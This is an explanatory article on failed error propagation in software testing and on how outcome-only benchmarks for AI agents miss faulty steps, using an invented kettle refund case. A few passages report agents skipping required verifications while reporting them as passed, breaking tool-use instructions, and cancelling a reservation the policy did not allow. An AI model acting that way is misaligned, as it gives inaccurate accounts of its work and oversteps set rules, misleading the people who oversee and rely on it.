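# Failed error propagation in AI agent runs, and what outcome-only evaluation misses

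## Faults, errors, failures and the checks that look for them

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Testers usually compare the final output. They have long known that this can miss errors, because a program can go wrong internally and still produce the right answer. They call one form of this failed error propagation. Most benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools over many steps, similarly inspect the state left when the agent stops. An agent may open the wrong record, misread a rule or skip a check and still reach the right result. Where people who rely on agents should put their checks depends partly on how well the testers' theory of hidden errors fits these runs.

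### A loop that starts one place too late

Software testers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, all of which are called bugs in everyday speech. A *fault* is a defect in the software, such as a wrong line of code. An *error* is an incorrect internal state that the fault produces when the program runs (testers also say that the fault has infected the state). A *failure* is externally visible behaviour that breaks the specification. In *Introduction to Software Testing*, Ammann and Offutt compare the three to a visit to the doctor, where the patient's symptoms are failures, the ailment is the fault, and the irregular heartbeat that the doctor finds is an error.

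Ammann and Offutt's standard program example is numZero, a short function meant to count the zeros in a list. List positions are numbered from 0, but the loop starts at position 1. This fault means the function never reads the first entry. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026) traces the function on two inputs. Given the list 4, 6, 0, it correctly returns 1. Given 0, 4, 6, it returns 0 instead of 1.

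Both executions contain an error just after the loop begins, when the position counter holds 1 where a correct program would hold 0. With the first list, the count is still right because the entry the loop missed was a 4. With the second list, the missed entry was a zero, so the error passes into the count and from there into the returned value. The 1 is an error only by comparison with the state a correct program would have reached at that point, and that comparison is harder to make when the thing under test is an agent with several acceptable ways of doing its job.

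All of this applies beyond toy programs. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), whose definitions cover systems from single logic gates to networks with human operators, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues point out that many errors never reach a system's external state. They place failure at the interface where a user receives the service. An error can therefore exist inside the system for some time before the user receives incorrect service, if that ever happens.

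Testing also requires an *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether observed behaviour is correct, such as whether 1 is the right answer for the list 4, 6, 0. It can be an assertion in the code, a test with an expected value, a written rule, or another model acting as judge. *LLM-Based Test Oracles (2026)*, a literature review, illustrates the difficulty with a leap-year function that returns false for 1900. Somebody must establish that 1900 was not a leap year before a test can pass or fail that result. An oracle also covers only part of what happens. One that checks only numZero's returned value will accept the run on 4, 6, 0, while one that also checks the position counter will reject it.

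### A refund, step by step

A *run* is one complete execution of an agent, including its messages, its tool calls, the observations the tools return and the final result. Papers often call it a "trajectory". Customer service is a convenient setting because the rules are explicit and the actions have consequences. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used customer service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent uses a shop's or an airline's database tools under a written policy. In an invented case in the same style, a customer asks for a refund on a $60 kettle from a shop that refunds items up to 30 days after delivery.

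1. The agent verifies the customer, by asking for an email address and matching it to an account.
2. It looks up the order: one kettle, $60, paid by card.
3. It reads the refund policy, which states the 30-day limit and requires the agent to confirm the delivery date with the carrier before paying.
4. It checks eligibility by calling the carrier's tracking tool. The kettle arrived 12 days ago, so the customer qualifies.
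5. It calls the refund tool with the order number, the card and the amount.
6. It replies that $60 is on its way back to the card.

Only the fifth step changes the shop's records. The others read information or pass it on.

Testers' terms also apply to agent runs, but "fault" needs a broader meaning. In a program, a fault is a static defect, present in the code before anyone runs it. In a run, it is a wrong step, which can be something the agent does or omits at a particular moment. Suppose the customer had bought a toaster in the same order and the agent used the order total of $95 instead of the kettle's price. That misreading is the fault. The error is the $95 now recorded as the amount due in the agent's working record. The failure occurs when $95 reaches the card.

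Whether a faulty step does any harm depends partly on the tools. Yao and colleagues wrote some of their rules into the software. For example, the tool for exchanging goods returns an error if the order has not arrived. Other rules exist only in the policy document. The airline policy lists the conditions for cancelling a flight and then states that "The API does not check these for the agent" (the API is the set of tools). The refund tool in the kettle case does not check the rules either, and will pay whoever the agent names.

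### Three ways of checking the end of a run

An *outcome check* is an oracle that evaluates only the end of a run. Agent benchmarks use three main kinds, which differ in what they leave out.

The simplest check reads the final answer or reply. For the kettle, it might search the agent's last message for "$60". This is easy to run, but a reply is only the agent's own account of what it did, and that account is sometimes wrong. *HANDBOOK.md (2026)*, a benchmark of agents working under long rulebooks, records runs in which the agent skipped a required verification and carried on as if it had passed. The benchmark's failure analysis rates the agent's self-report as the least reliable item in the run. String matching can also fail a good reply. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks (2026)* describes a case in which a customer wanted the total cost of their other upcoming flights, which were $402 and $306,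 and the agent answered $708. The checker was looking for the string "1628" and marked the run as failed, although the final database and all five expected tool actions were correct.

A more reliable check inspects the environment after the run instead of relying on the agent's report. τ-bench compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The rules permit only the return or the exchange, so the customer prefers whichever saves more money and asks for both amounts. To pass, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and its messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The score is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the database is correct, r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required facts,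 and each is otherwise 0. Calls that only read the database do not affect the score, regardless of how many the agent makes.

Yao and colleagues had good reasons for this design. Two competent agents can take very different routes through the same conversation, and judging the routes would need people, who are slow and disagree. So the researchers wrote each task to allow only one correct final database, rewording the customer's instructions after trial runs until no ambiguity seemed to remain, and had a program do the comparison. They acknowledged that a score of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run, since an agent could issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit yes, which the policy requires. Their defence was that the benchmark was already hard enough, which was fair in 2024, when the best agent passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of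 the airline ones. This defence weakens as scores rise, because more of what an evaluator wants to learn is then about differences among runs that passed.

The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets a task combine the database comparison and the required facts with three further checks: assertions about the final state ("the customer's service is connected"), assertions in plain language about the conversation, and a test of whether the expected tool calls occurred at all. The last of these does examine the agent's actions, but each task uses only a subset of the checks, and tasks in the new telecom domain use only assertions about the final state. According to the comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld's tests check for unintended changes as well as intended ones, and ToolSandbox scores intermediate milestones and forbidden events along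 with the final result. Outcome-only evaluation is therefore a common practice, but some benchmarks depart from it.

All of these comparisons need a correct outcome written down in advance, which a live refund desk does not have. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, notes that deployed services instead rely on a second language model, which reads the transcript and returns pass or fail.

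The usual check for coding agents is to run tests on the finished patch, the edits that the agent proposes to a codebase. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, each with the tests that the human developers added when they fixed the problem. The evaluator applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. Each task has at least one test that must go from failing to passing, which shows that the reported problem is gone. Other tests, a median of 51 per task, check that behaviour that worked before still works. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The agent never sees the tests, and the tests don't measure how it worked, such as whether it reproduced the problem first or guessed.

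A patch is itself a program, so, like numZero, it can contain a fault that the available tests don't expose. This is a practical concern for coding benchmarks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, because many tests rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. By July 2026 it had withdrawn that recommendation too, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. The tasks most relevant here have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers put 9.4% of the benchmark in that group, and an automated review put 4.1% there.

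### Checking the steps

A *step check* is an oracle that examines the intermediate actions of a run. For the refund, it could be a single rule applied to the log of tool calls: no refund unless the agent has already called the tracking tool for the same order. *PolicyGuide (2026)* reports a similar measure. It covers every successful call that changed data in runs that passed the outcome check, and counts a call as a near miss if the agent had not first made all the look-ups that the policy requires. The measure is the share of these calls that are near misses.

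Other rules govern how an agent does its work. *Willful Disobedience (2026)* examined runs with perfect τ²-bench scores for breaches of the agent's instructions, and found some in which the agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool it was required to use. One agent wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. The sum is correct, so a check on the final state does not detect the breach.

Step checks are harder to write than checks on the final database, because they have to specify which routes are acceptable, while a database can be judged without considering how the agent reached it. A careless step check will fail good work. For example, an agent can acceptably read the refund policy before it opens the order, but a check that requires the numbered sequence above would reject that run. Checking for the right tool calls is also not always enough. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task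 Completion*, argue that a log of calls and parameters doesn't show whether the agent told the customer the truth about the policy or the data it had retrieved, so they audit what the agent says as well as what it does.

### A correct refund without the eligibility check

Now suppose the agent skips the fourth step, checking with the carrier when the kettle arrived. It verifies the customer, finds the order, reads the policy and then calls the refund tool. The kettle did arrive 12 days ago, so the customer is entitled to the money. The agent refunds $60 to the right card and reports this accurately in its reply.

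The run passes a check on the reply, because the amount is correct. It also passes a check on the final database, which holds exactly the records that the careful run would have left. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and only writing changes the database. An eligibility check is a read, so skipping it does not affect the database. The run fails the step check on the tool log because the log contains no eligibility check.

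If the kettle had arrived three months ago, the same omission would have led to a refund that the shop should have refused, and the database comparison would have caught it. Im describes a failure that this kind of comparison caught. An airline agent cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, so the final database differed from the expected one and the run failed. A model acting as judge passed the same run after reading its polite, smooth conversation. As with the two lists for numZero, the fault is the same in both kettle cases, and the input determines whether it shows in the result.

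The lucky case matters even though nobody lost any money, because a benchmark score is supposed to predict what an agent will do with the next customer. If nine in ten customers in a test set fall within the 30 days, an agent that never looks up a delivery date can pass nine tasks in ten. On those nine, it scores the same as an agent that always looks up the date. Cao and colleagues call such results corrupt successes, and several groups have since counted how often they occur.

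In failed error propagation, as testers use the term, a program executes a fault and its state becomes wrong, but the difference never reaches the point that the oracle checks. The refund run certainly has a fault, but it is less clear that any state went wrong. The shop's database never held a false entry. However, the run's log differs from that of the careful run from the fourth step onwards, and Barres and colleagues count a run's history as part of its state. If the policy requires the date check, an auditor could also call the omission itself a failure, complete when the agent moved on, with no error that needed to propagate. The refund run may therefore be a case of failed error propagation, or of a different problem that produces the same passing score. What testers have learned about placing checks inside a program should largely carry over to agents if the problem is the same, but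 otherwise some of that advice may put the checks in the wrong place.

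## The conditions a fault must meet to be detected

Testers divide the path from a fault to a failed test into three conditions, and whether the refund without a date check counts as failed error propagation depends on this division. The program has to run the faulty code, the fault has to make the program's state wrong, and the wrong state has to change something the test examines. If any of these does not happen, the test passes. Depending on which condition failed, the tester may need a different input or a check in a different place.

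### One wrong line and a hundred inputs

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults*, introduce the problem with a short function. For positive inputs it does this:

```
x = 3 * x      (fault: the correct line is x = x + 2)
x = x % 4      (the remainder after dividing by 4)
return x
```

When the input is 4, the faulty line produces 12 where the correct line would produce 6. These leave remainders of 0 and 2, so the function returns the wrong number. When the input is 5, the two versions produce 15 and 7, which both leave a remainder of 3, so the function still returns the right number.

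| Input | x after the first line (faulty, correct) | Returned value (faulty, correct) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | State never wrong |
| 2 | 6, 4 | 2, 0 | Visible failure |
| 3 | 9, 5 | 1, 1 | State wrong, output right |
| 4 | 12, 6 | 0, 2 | Visible failure |
| 5 | 15, 7 | 3, 3 | State wrong, output right |

For any positive input x, the faulty and correct values after the first line differ by 3x − (x + 2), which is 2(x − 1). Taking the remainder removes that difference exactly when x is odd, because the difference is then a multiple of 4. So among the inputs from 1 to 100, all 50 even numbers cause a visible failure. The 49 odd numbers from 3 to 99 put a wrong value in x, but the next line removes the difference. The input 1 never makes the state wrong, because 3 × 1 and 1 + 2 are both 3.

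A check placed right after the faulty line, comparing x with the input plus 2, catches the fault on 99 of the 100 inputs, while a check on the returned value catches it on 50. No check on the program's state can catch the fault on the input 1, because the state is the same as in a correct run throughout. The early check requires knowing what x should be halfway through the function, and in a case this small, anyone who can write that check already knows what the faulty line should have been.

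### Estimating where a fault could survive testing

*PIE* (Voas, 1992) treats these conditions as probabilities. PIE stands for propagation, infection and execution, the reverse of the order in which they happen. The method estimates three probabilities: that the program executes a given location, that the location affects the program's data, and that the affected data changes the output. In the example, with every input from 1 to 100 equally likely, the execution probability is 1. The probability that the fault infects the state is 99/100, and the probability that an infected state leads to a wrong output is 50/99. Multiplying them gives 0.5, the share of inputs that produce a wrong output.

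Any of the three can be low enough to hide a fault. Voas's doctoral thesis, *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis on computer programs* (1990), gives an example of each. A program may rarely run the faulty line. Or the line may take x modulo 10,000,000 when x is almost always below 100, so many wrong constants would give the same result as 10,000,000. Or the program may output x × y when y is almost always zero, so a wrong x has almost no effect.

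These probabilities are easy to calculate once someone has found the fault. Voas wanted to estimate them beforehand, to show where a fault could go unnoticed. Voas, Morell and Miller (1991) called this sensitivity analysis in *Predicting where faults can hide from testing*. Voas's *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* sets out the procedure for each estimate.

Execution is the simplest condition to estimate. The analyst adds a print statement at each location and runs the program on random inputs, preferably sampled to match real use. The estimate is the share of inputs that reach the location, counting each input once even if it runs the location many times.

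To estimate infection, the analyst makes a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault, such as a wrong variable or a wrong operator. The analyst runs the original line and the altered line from the same state, sampled from those that occur just before that point, and compares the resulting states. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller give the example of a location that runs 1,000 times. The mutant produces a different state 345 times, so its infection estimate is 0.345. Each location needs several mutants, because some faults are much more disruptive than others.

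To estimate propagation, the analyst stops the program just after the location, overwrites one variable with a random value and lets the program continue. If the output differs from the undisturbed run's in 3 out of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.3. Voas's formula for a 95% interval is p ± 2√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimate and n is the number of attempts, which gives a margin of about 0.29 here. If the output differs in 345 out of 1,000 attempts, the margin is about 0.03.

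Each procedure compares the program with an altered version of itself, so a computer can run it without an oracle to determine which outputs are correct. However, the results depend on the alterations. Voas had hoped to generate mutants that behave like the faults programmers make, but decided this would take too many resources and generated them by fixed rules instead.

Estimating propagation from random damage would make the fault in the remainder function look easier to detect than it is. Overwriting x with a random whole number after the first line would change the remainder about three times in four, giving an estimate near 0.75. The actual fault propagates from only 50 of its 99 infected states, or about 0.51. Its errors are always even, which makes them more likely than arbitrary numbers to be multiples of 4, and those leave the remainder unchanged.

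Voas's metric combines the estimates in a weighted average, which seems a poor fit for conditions that must all hold. Suppose every input reaches a location and every mutant there infects the state, but no change to the state ever affects the output. With equal weights, the location scores 0.67, although no fault there could cause a failure. Multiplying the estimates would give zero. Several applications in the thesis use more cautious values, taking the lowest infection and propagation estimates found at each location.

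### The RIP model and its origins

Testers today more often use the RIP model (reachability, infection and propagation), which Ammann and Offutt teach in their textbook. Its conditions are nearly the same as Voas's, but they describe a single test. The test must reach the location of the fault, the program's state must then be incorrect, and the incorrect state must make some output or part of the final state incorrect. For one test on a deterministic program, each condition is either met or not, so probabilities apply only across many inputs.

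Both models go back to work in the 1980s. In 1984 Larry Morell described a "creation" condition, under which a fault produces an initial error, and a "propagation" condition, under which that error reaches the output. In 1988 Jeff Offutt made reaching the fault a separate condition and called the three conditions reachability, necessity and sufficiency. Thompson, Richardson and Clarke (1993), in *An Information Flow Model of Fault Detection*, credit both but argue that neither fully describes how an error persists on its way to the output.

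Their own model, RELAY, traces an error step by step. A wrong value first arises in the smallest part of an expression that contains the fault. The whole statement's result is wrong only if the error persists through the rest of that expression. Another statement may then use the wrong value in a calculation (data dependence), or the value may send the program down the wrong branch, so that it runs statements it should have skipped (control dependence). An error can spread along several chains of these dependences at once, and it may disappear along one but not another.

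Thompson and colleagues trace five inputs through a small module that adds two numbers where it should multiply them. On all five, the sum differs from the product, so the fault infects the state every time. Only two of the inputs produce a wrong output:

- With the first input, a later multiplication turns both the wrong value and the right one into 0.
- With the second, the error survives that multiplication. The program then uses the result only to choose a branch, and the wrong value leads to the same branch as the right one.
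- With the third, the program takes the wrong branch, but both branches happen to compute the same values.
- With the fourth, the wrong branch computes one wrong value, and the module outputs 36 instead of 24.
- With the fifth, the wrong branch computes two wrong values, and the output is 258 instead of 0.

The third input is the most relevant to agents, because the program behaved differently from a correct one and still produced the same result. Thompson and colleagues did not expect testers to trace real programs this way. The analysis was extremely complex even for small modules, and they suggested it mainly for critical systems. They also assumed that the program has only one fault, or that its faults do not mask one another. Voas notes in his thesis that when faults can mask one another, removing one can increase the failure rate.

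### The oracle has to examine the part that is wrong

A program's final state can contain thousands of values, and a test usually checks only a few of them. Ammann and Offutt therefore use a four-part version of the model, RIPR, whose last condition, "reveal", requires the tester to observe at least part of what is incorrect in the final state.

Jahangirova and colleagues describe a changed version of the remainder function that returns only whether x is at least 0. Every remainder is at least 0, so the faulty and correct versions would both return "true" for all 100 inputs. In 50 of those runs, x would still hold a wrong value just before the function returned. Checking x at that point would catch all 50 errors, while checking the returned value would catch none. Whether this is a failure of propagation or of revealing depends on whether x counts as part of the final state.

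*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2019) gives a more clear-cut example. A program stores a set of items along with a version number that should go up by one whenever someone adds an item. The researchers deleted the code that raises the number. An existing test that adds one item and asserts that the set's size is 1 still passes, even though the version number is 0 when it should be 1. The test has access to the object that holds the version number, but no assertion checks that number.

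They did the same on a larger scale in 15 Java projects, emptying one method at a time and substituting a fixed value where the method had to return something. They then examined 312 changes that the existing tests had executed without detecting. In 114 cases, the change never infected the state. In 115, it did, but the difference disappeared before it reached the test. In the remaining 83, the difference reached the test, but no assertion checked it. One project supplied 118 of the 312 changes, and the proportions varied widely between projects, so the roughly even split may not hold elsewhere.

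This classification is useful because each group needs a different repair. When a method for comparing sets was altered to always return "equal", it still passed because the only test compared two empty sets. That test needs another input. When a method that reports whether a set is empty was altered to always return "yes", it passed because the test used it only while finding the common elements of two sets that had none. A test that calls the method directly would catch the change. For the version number, adding one assertion to the existing test is enough.

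In *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024), Du, Palepu and Jones used a standard mutation tool to make small changes to ten Java programs, producing faulty versions called mutants. The programs' tests missed 13,484 mutants. For 5,504 of these, or 41%, at least one existing test could have caught the mutant with an added assertion and no new input. The share ranged from 19% to 84% across the programs. To avoid mistaking timestamps and other unstable values for errors, the researchers ran each original program ten times and ignored whatever varied. They calculated that 1,684 well-chosen assertions would catch all 5,504 mutants.

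The figures from both studies cover only artificial faults that had already escaped the tests, so they don't measure how often real faults escape. But they show that weak oracles account for a substantial part of what tests miss, even when the test inputs are good enough.

### Coincidental correctness and failed error propagation

Researchers have used "error masking", "fault masking" and "coincidental correctness" for overlapping ideas, and sometimes the same term for different ones. Jahangirova and colleagues propose definitions that make the studies comparable. Coincidental correctness occurs when a program executes a fault that does not affect its output. Failed error propagation is the narrower case in which the fault makes the program's state wrong but not its output. In the original remainder function, 50 inputs are coincidentally correct, and 49 of them, all except the input 1, are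 cases of failed error propagation.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction in different terms. It calls coincidental correctness "weak" when a test executes the fault without infecting the state, and "strong" when a test infects the state without affecting the output. Its example of the weak kind is a function that finds the median of three numbers but has a line that assigns y instead of x. With 3, 3 and 5, x and y are equal, so the line still assigns the right value. With 2, 1 and 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2.

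Published figures depend heavily on the definition used. Abou Assi and colleagues cite an earlier study by members of their group that examined 19,873 tests of programs with deliberately inserted faults and classed 56.4% of the tests as weak coincidentally correct and 15.7% as strong. In Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java projects, they found about 38 times as many strong coincidentally correct tests as failing ones. That ratio is based on the number of tests, not faults, so a single fault in code that hundreds of tests use can add hundreds of tests to the strong count.

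The distinction matters most when deciding where to place checks. On input 1, moving the check earlier does not help and the tester has to try another number, while on the other 49 inputs it is enough to move the check to the line after the fault. In this respect, the refund without a date check is more like those 49, because a check on the tool log catches the omission without the tester having to try a different customer.

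### Weak and strong mutation testing

Mutation testing uses "weak" and "strong" in a different sense from the one above. A tester creates many mutants and runs the existing tests on each. A test "kills" a mutant if it distinguishes it from the original, and the share of mutants killed is a measure of how good the tests are. Weak and strong mutation testing differ in where they compare the mutant with the original.

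In weak mutation testing, which William Howden introduced in 1982, a mutant is killed if it infects the program's state. Strong mutation testing also requires the infection to reach an observable output or make an assertion fail (*Using State Infection Conditions to Detect Equivalent Mutants and Speed up Mutation Analysis*, 2013). Suppose a mutant replaces x + 2 with 3 × x, and a tester runs it with x set to 3, 5 and 7. All three inputs infect the state, which kills the mutant under the weak criterion, but it survives under the strong one because the infection never reaches an output or makes an assertion fail. Tests can therefore get a perfect weak mutation score even if their output checks would never catch the fault.

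Weak mutation is still useful as a filter. If a test doesn't infect a mutant's state, it cannot kill that mutant under the strong criterion either, so there is no need to run the test on it. In the 2013 study, this filter reduced the number of mutants to analyse by 12% and the total running time by 26% on average, compared with skipping only the tests that never reach the altered code.

PIE's infection estimate closely resembles weak mutation, as Voas acknowledges. But mutation testing is used to evaluate tests by how many mutants they kill, while infection analysis estimates how often a fault at a given location in the program would change the state.

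### How many tests it takes

Suppose each random test reveals a particular fault with probability q. A single test misses it with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, N of them all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Voas and Miller take this formula from Richard Hamlet's work on "probable correctness". For a 95% chance of detection, (1 − q)^N must be no more than 0.05, which means

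N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

With q = 0.5, as for the output check on the remainder function, the right-hand side is 4.3, so the tester needs 5 tests. With q = 0.01, it is 298.1, and the tester needs 299. When q is small, the number of tests needed is approximately 3/q.

Because q is the product of the probabilities along the chain, it can be very small even when none of them is. If one input in ten reaches a faulty line, and the probabilities of infection and propagation are 0.345 and 0.3 (Voas and Miller's illustrative figures), then q is about 0.01 and a check on the output needs 288 tests. A check right after the line doesn't require the error to propagate, so q rises to 0.0345 and 86 tests are enough. Even a perfect check there can't detect the fault on the nine inputs in ten that never reach the line.

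The same arithmetic applies to the invented refund desk, where nine customers in ten are within the 30-day limit. An agent that never checks the delivery date produces a visibly wrong outcome for one customer in ten, so q is 0.1. An outcome check therefore needs 29 refund tasks for a 95% chance of exposing the habit, while a check on the tool log needs only one. These figures assume that the customers are a random sample and that the agent omits the check every time. A benchmark designer who knows what to look for can expose the habit with far fewer outcome-checked tasks by deliberately including a customer whose kettle was delivered more than 30 days ago.

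A program can pass a long series of tests and still contain a fault. A fault that causes a failure on one input in a thousand has a 74% chance of going undetected in 299 random tests. Voas and Miller hoped to use PIE to show that a fault anywhere in the program would probably cause failures more often than that. Testing would then only have to rule out faults that cause frequent failures. They called the technique experimental and did not yet know whether industrial programs could be written so that faults would cause failures that often.

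## Why an error can disappear inside a program

How often a fault causes a failure depends partly on what the program does after the faulty line. Some programs carry a wrong value all the way to the output, while others lose it within a statement or two.

The simplest reason is that many operations give the same result for different inputs. Rounding to the nearest dollar turns both $59.80 and $60.20 into $60, and multiplying by zero turns everything into zero. Taking the remainder after dividing by 4, which hid the faulty line on half the inputs in the earlier example, is another such operation.

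A program may also overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it. Control software that reads a sensor every few milliseconds replaces a bad reading on the next cycle. If no calculation used the bad reading in the meantime, it has no further effect.

A program can also take the right branch despite a wrong value, as in one of the traces by Thompson and colleagues. If a shop's software records that a kettle arrived 21 days ago when it really arrived 12 days ago, a test for the 30-day limit gives the same result for both numbers.

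Errors can also disappear when two safeguards block the same mistake. For example, an order form and the payment code might both reject orders for zero items. If a programmer accidentally deletes the form's check, the form wrongly accepts an empty order, which is an error, but the payment code then rejects it and the customer gets a refusal as before. Deleting only the payment code's check would do no visible harm either, because the form would stop the order first. Someone who tested the system by removing one safeguard at a time could wrongly conclude that neither was necessary.

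### How much information a computation loses

Clark and Hierons (2011), in *Squeeziness*, treat everything the program does after the faulty line as a function that takes the program's state and returns an output. Two different states *collide* if the function returns the same output for both. An error can disappear only if the wrong state collides with the right one, so errors have more chances to disappear when the function causes many collisions.

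They measure this with entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a value, in bits. If a value X takes each possibility x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The entropy of n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n bits. A fair coin toss therefore has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among four equally likely values has 2 bits, and a value that is certain has 0.

*Squeeziness* is the entropy that a deterministic function f loses between its input I and its output O:

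Sq(f) = H(I) − H(O).

Suppose a program takes the remainder of x divided by 4, where x is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. The input has log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of information. Each of the four remainders comes from exactly 25 numbers, so the output has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the step loses 4.64 bits. This loss equals log₂ 25, the uncertainty left about x once the remainder is known.

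Most operations lose less information. *An Information Theoretic Notion of Software Testability* (Patel, Hierons and Clark, 2022) uses the example of multiplying the results of two dice. The 36 possible rolls have 5.17 bits of information and the products have 4.04, so the multiplication loses 1.13 bits. Some products, such as 36, identify the roll exactly, while a product of 4 could have come from three different rolls.

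An older measure, the domain-to-range ratio, divides the number of possible inputs by the number of possible outputs. It ignores how the inputs are spread among the outputs. For example, a function with six inputs and two outputs has a ratio of 3 whether it sends three inputs to each output or five to one and one to the other. Squeeziness, by contrast, is 1.58 bits for the even split and 1.93 for the uneven one. The probability that two different inputs chosen at random collide is 0.4 for the even split and 0.67 for the uneven one.

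### Why the loss does not fix the rate

The probability of a random collision is easy to calculate when all inputs are equally likely. If there are d possible inputs and mᵢ of them lead to output i, the probability that two different inputs collide is

Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) / d(d − 1).

If the fault replaced the correct value with a different one at random, the remainder step would hide the error about a quarter of the time (4 × 25 × 24 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.24). It hides the actual fault's errors about half the time because they are always even.

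Other faults in the same line would give very different rates, although the remainder step that follows is the same for all of them.

| Faulty line (correct: x + 2) | Size of the error | Infected inputs on which the remainder hides it |
|---|---|---|
| x + 3 | Always 1 | None of 100 |
| 3 × x | 2(x − 1) | 49 of 99 |
| x + 6 | Always 4 | All 100 |

Squeeziness therefore measures how much opportunity a program gives errors to disappear. How many actually do depends on which wrong values the fault produces.

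Squeeziness does not always rank functions in order of their random collision probability. Clark and Hierons give two tiny functions where the one that loses more information is less likely to produce a collision. Such exceptions seem to matter little for larger functions. In simulations with randomly generated functions of 100,000 to 100 million inputs, the correlation between squeeziness and collision probability was always above 0.96, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the domain-to-range ratio.

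All the functions in each of those comparisons had the same number of possible inputs. Squeeziness works much less well when that number varies. For example, a function that halves a whole number and rounds down turns 0 and 1 into 0, and 2 and 3 into 1. It loses 1 bit whether the input runs from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 99, but the probability that two random inputs collide is 1/3 for the short range and only 1/99 for the long one. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, fix this by dividing the loss by the entropy of the input, which gives 0.5 for the short range and 0.15 for the long one. In their simulations with varying input sizes, this normalised measure correlated with collision probability at 0.92 or higher. Plain squeeziness had almost no correlation in some of the experiments and at most 0.67 in the others.

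### Predicting failed propagation in real programs

Simulated functions might lose information differently from real software. Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, tested the link between information loss and failed error propagation on 30 programs with 7,140,000 test cases. They defined five measures of the information lost after a given statement. Some covered only the code reachable from that statement, and some followed a single path through the program. They then compared these measures with how often an incorrect state at the statement failed to produce an incorrect output.

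Failed error propagation affected about one test in ten on average. Two of the five measures had a rank correlation with failed propagation close to 0.95, so they ranked the cases by risk almost correctly. However, the remainder example suggests that a measure often could not predict the actual rate, which a rank correlation does not test.

The result has other limitations. The faults were mutants of C programs, and Jahangirova and colleagues counted 1,408 of them. The model assumes that a program has only one fault, outside any loop. After that fault, the faulty and correct programs run identical code and differ only in the state in which they start it. The experiment also used complete information about the entropy and the errors, which a tester working on a large program would not have. Androutsopoulos and her co-authors suggested that estimates requiring little computation might be possible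 in the longer term.

Testers also don't usually know where the fault is. Patel and her co-authors therefore measured the normalised loss of a whole program, from its first input to its final output, on 18 C programs. Its rank correlation with failed propagation was just over 0.77. A version that calculated the loss from every point in the program and weighted the results needed much more computation and reached only 0.78. The simple measure may be good enough to decide which programs need the most testing.

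Another use is choosing between tests that run the same line. In the version of the remainder program that Clark and Hierons discuss, the program takes the remainder only when x is positive. With an input of −5, the faulty line produces −15 instead of −3, and the program returns −15 unchanged. A tester who picks −5 instead of 5 avoids the step that hides the error and can see it in the output, without a check inside the program.

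### Where mutants' effects vanish

Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, measured how far errors travel in ten Java projects, using 43,577 mutants and more than 1.1 million test runs. They compared the state of each mutated program with that of the original when execution left the method containing the mutation, and again at the end of the test. They also recorded whether the test failed.

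Three of the projects show how much the results varied. The figures are percentages of all runs that executed a mutation, calculated from the flows the study reports.

| Project | No error found at either point | Error vanished before the end of the test | Error reached the end but the test passed | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commons-cli | 24.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 58.5 |
| jfreechart | 29.1 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 39.7 |
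| jline-reader | 19.6 | 5.7 | 52.7 | 22.0 |

Across the ten projects, the error disappeared between leaving the method and the end of the test in only 5.0% to 10.8% of runs. Of the errors that left the method, 85% to 93% were still present at the end of the test. The projects differed more in how often their tests failed when an error was present at the end. In jline-reader, only about 29% of these runs failed, compared with 60% to 95% in the other nine projects.

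These figures probably understate how often errors disappear, because the first comparison came only when the program left the method. If the remainder function were one of the mutated methods, an input of 5 would count as "no error found", since the wrong value disappears before the function returns. Crashes also raise the propagation rate, because an error that stops the program immediately cannot disappear later. In 25% to 53% of the failing runs that Du and colleagues analysed for this, the mutated method ended abnormally, for example by throwing an exception where the original would have returned a value.

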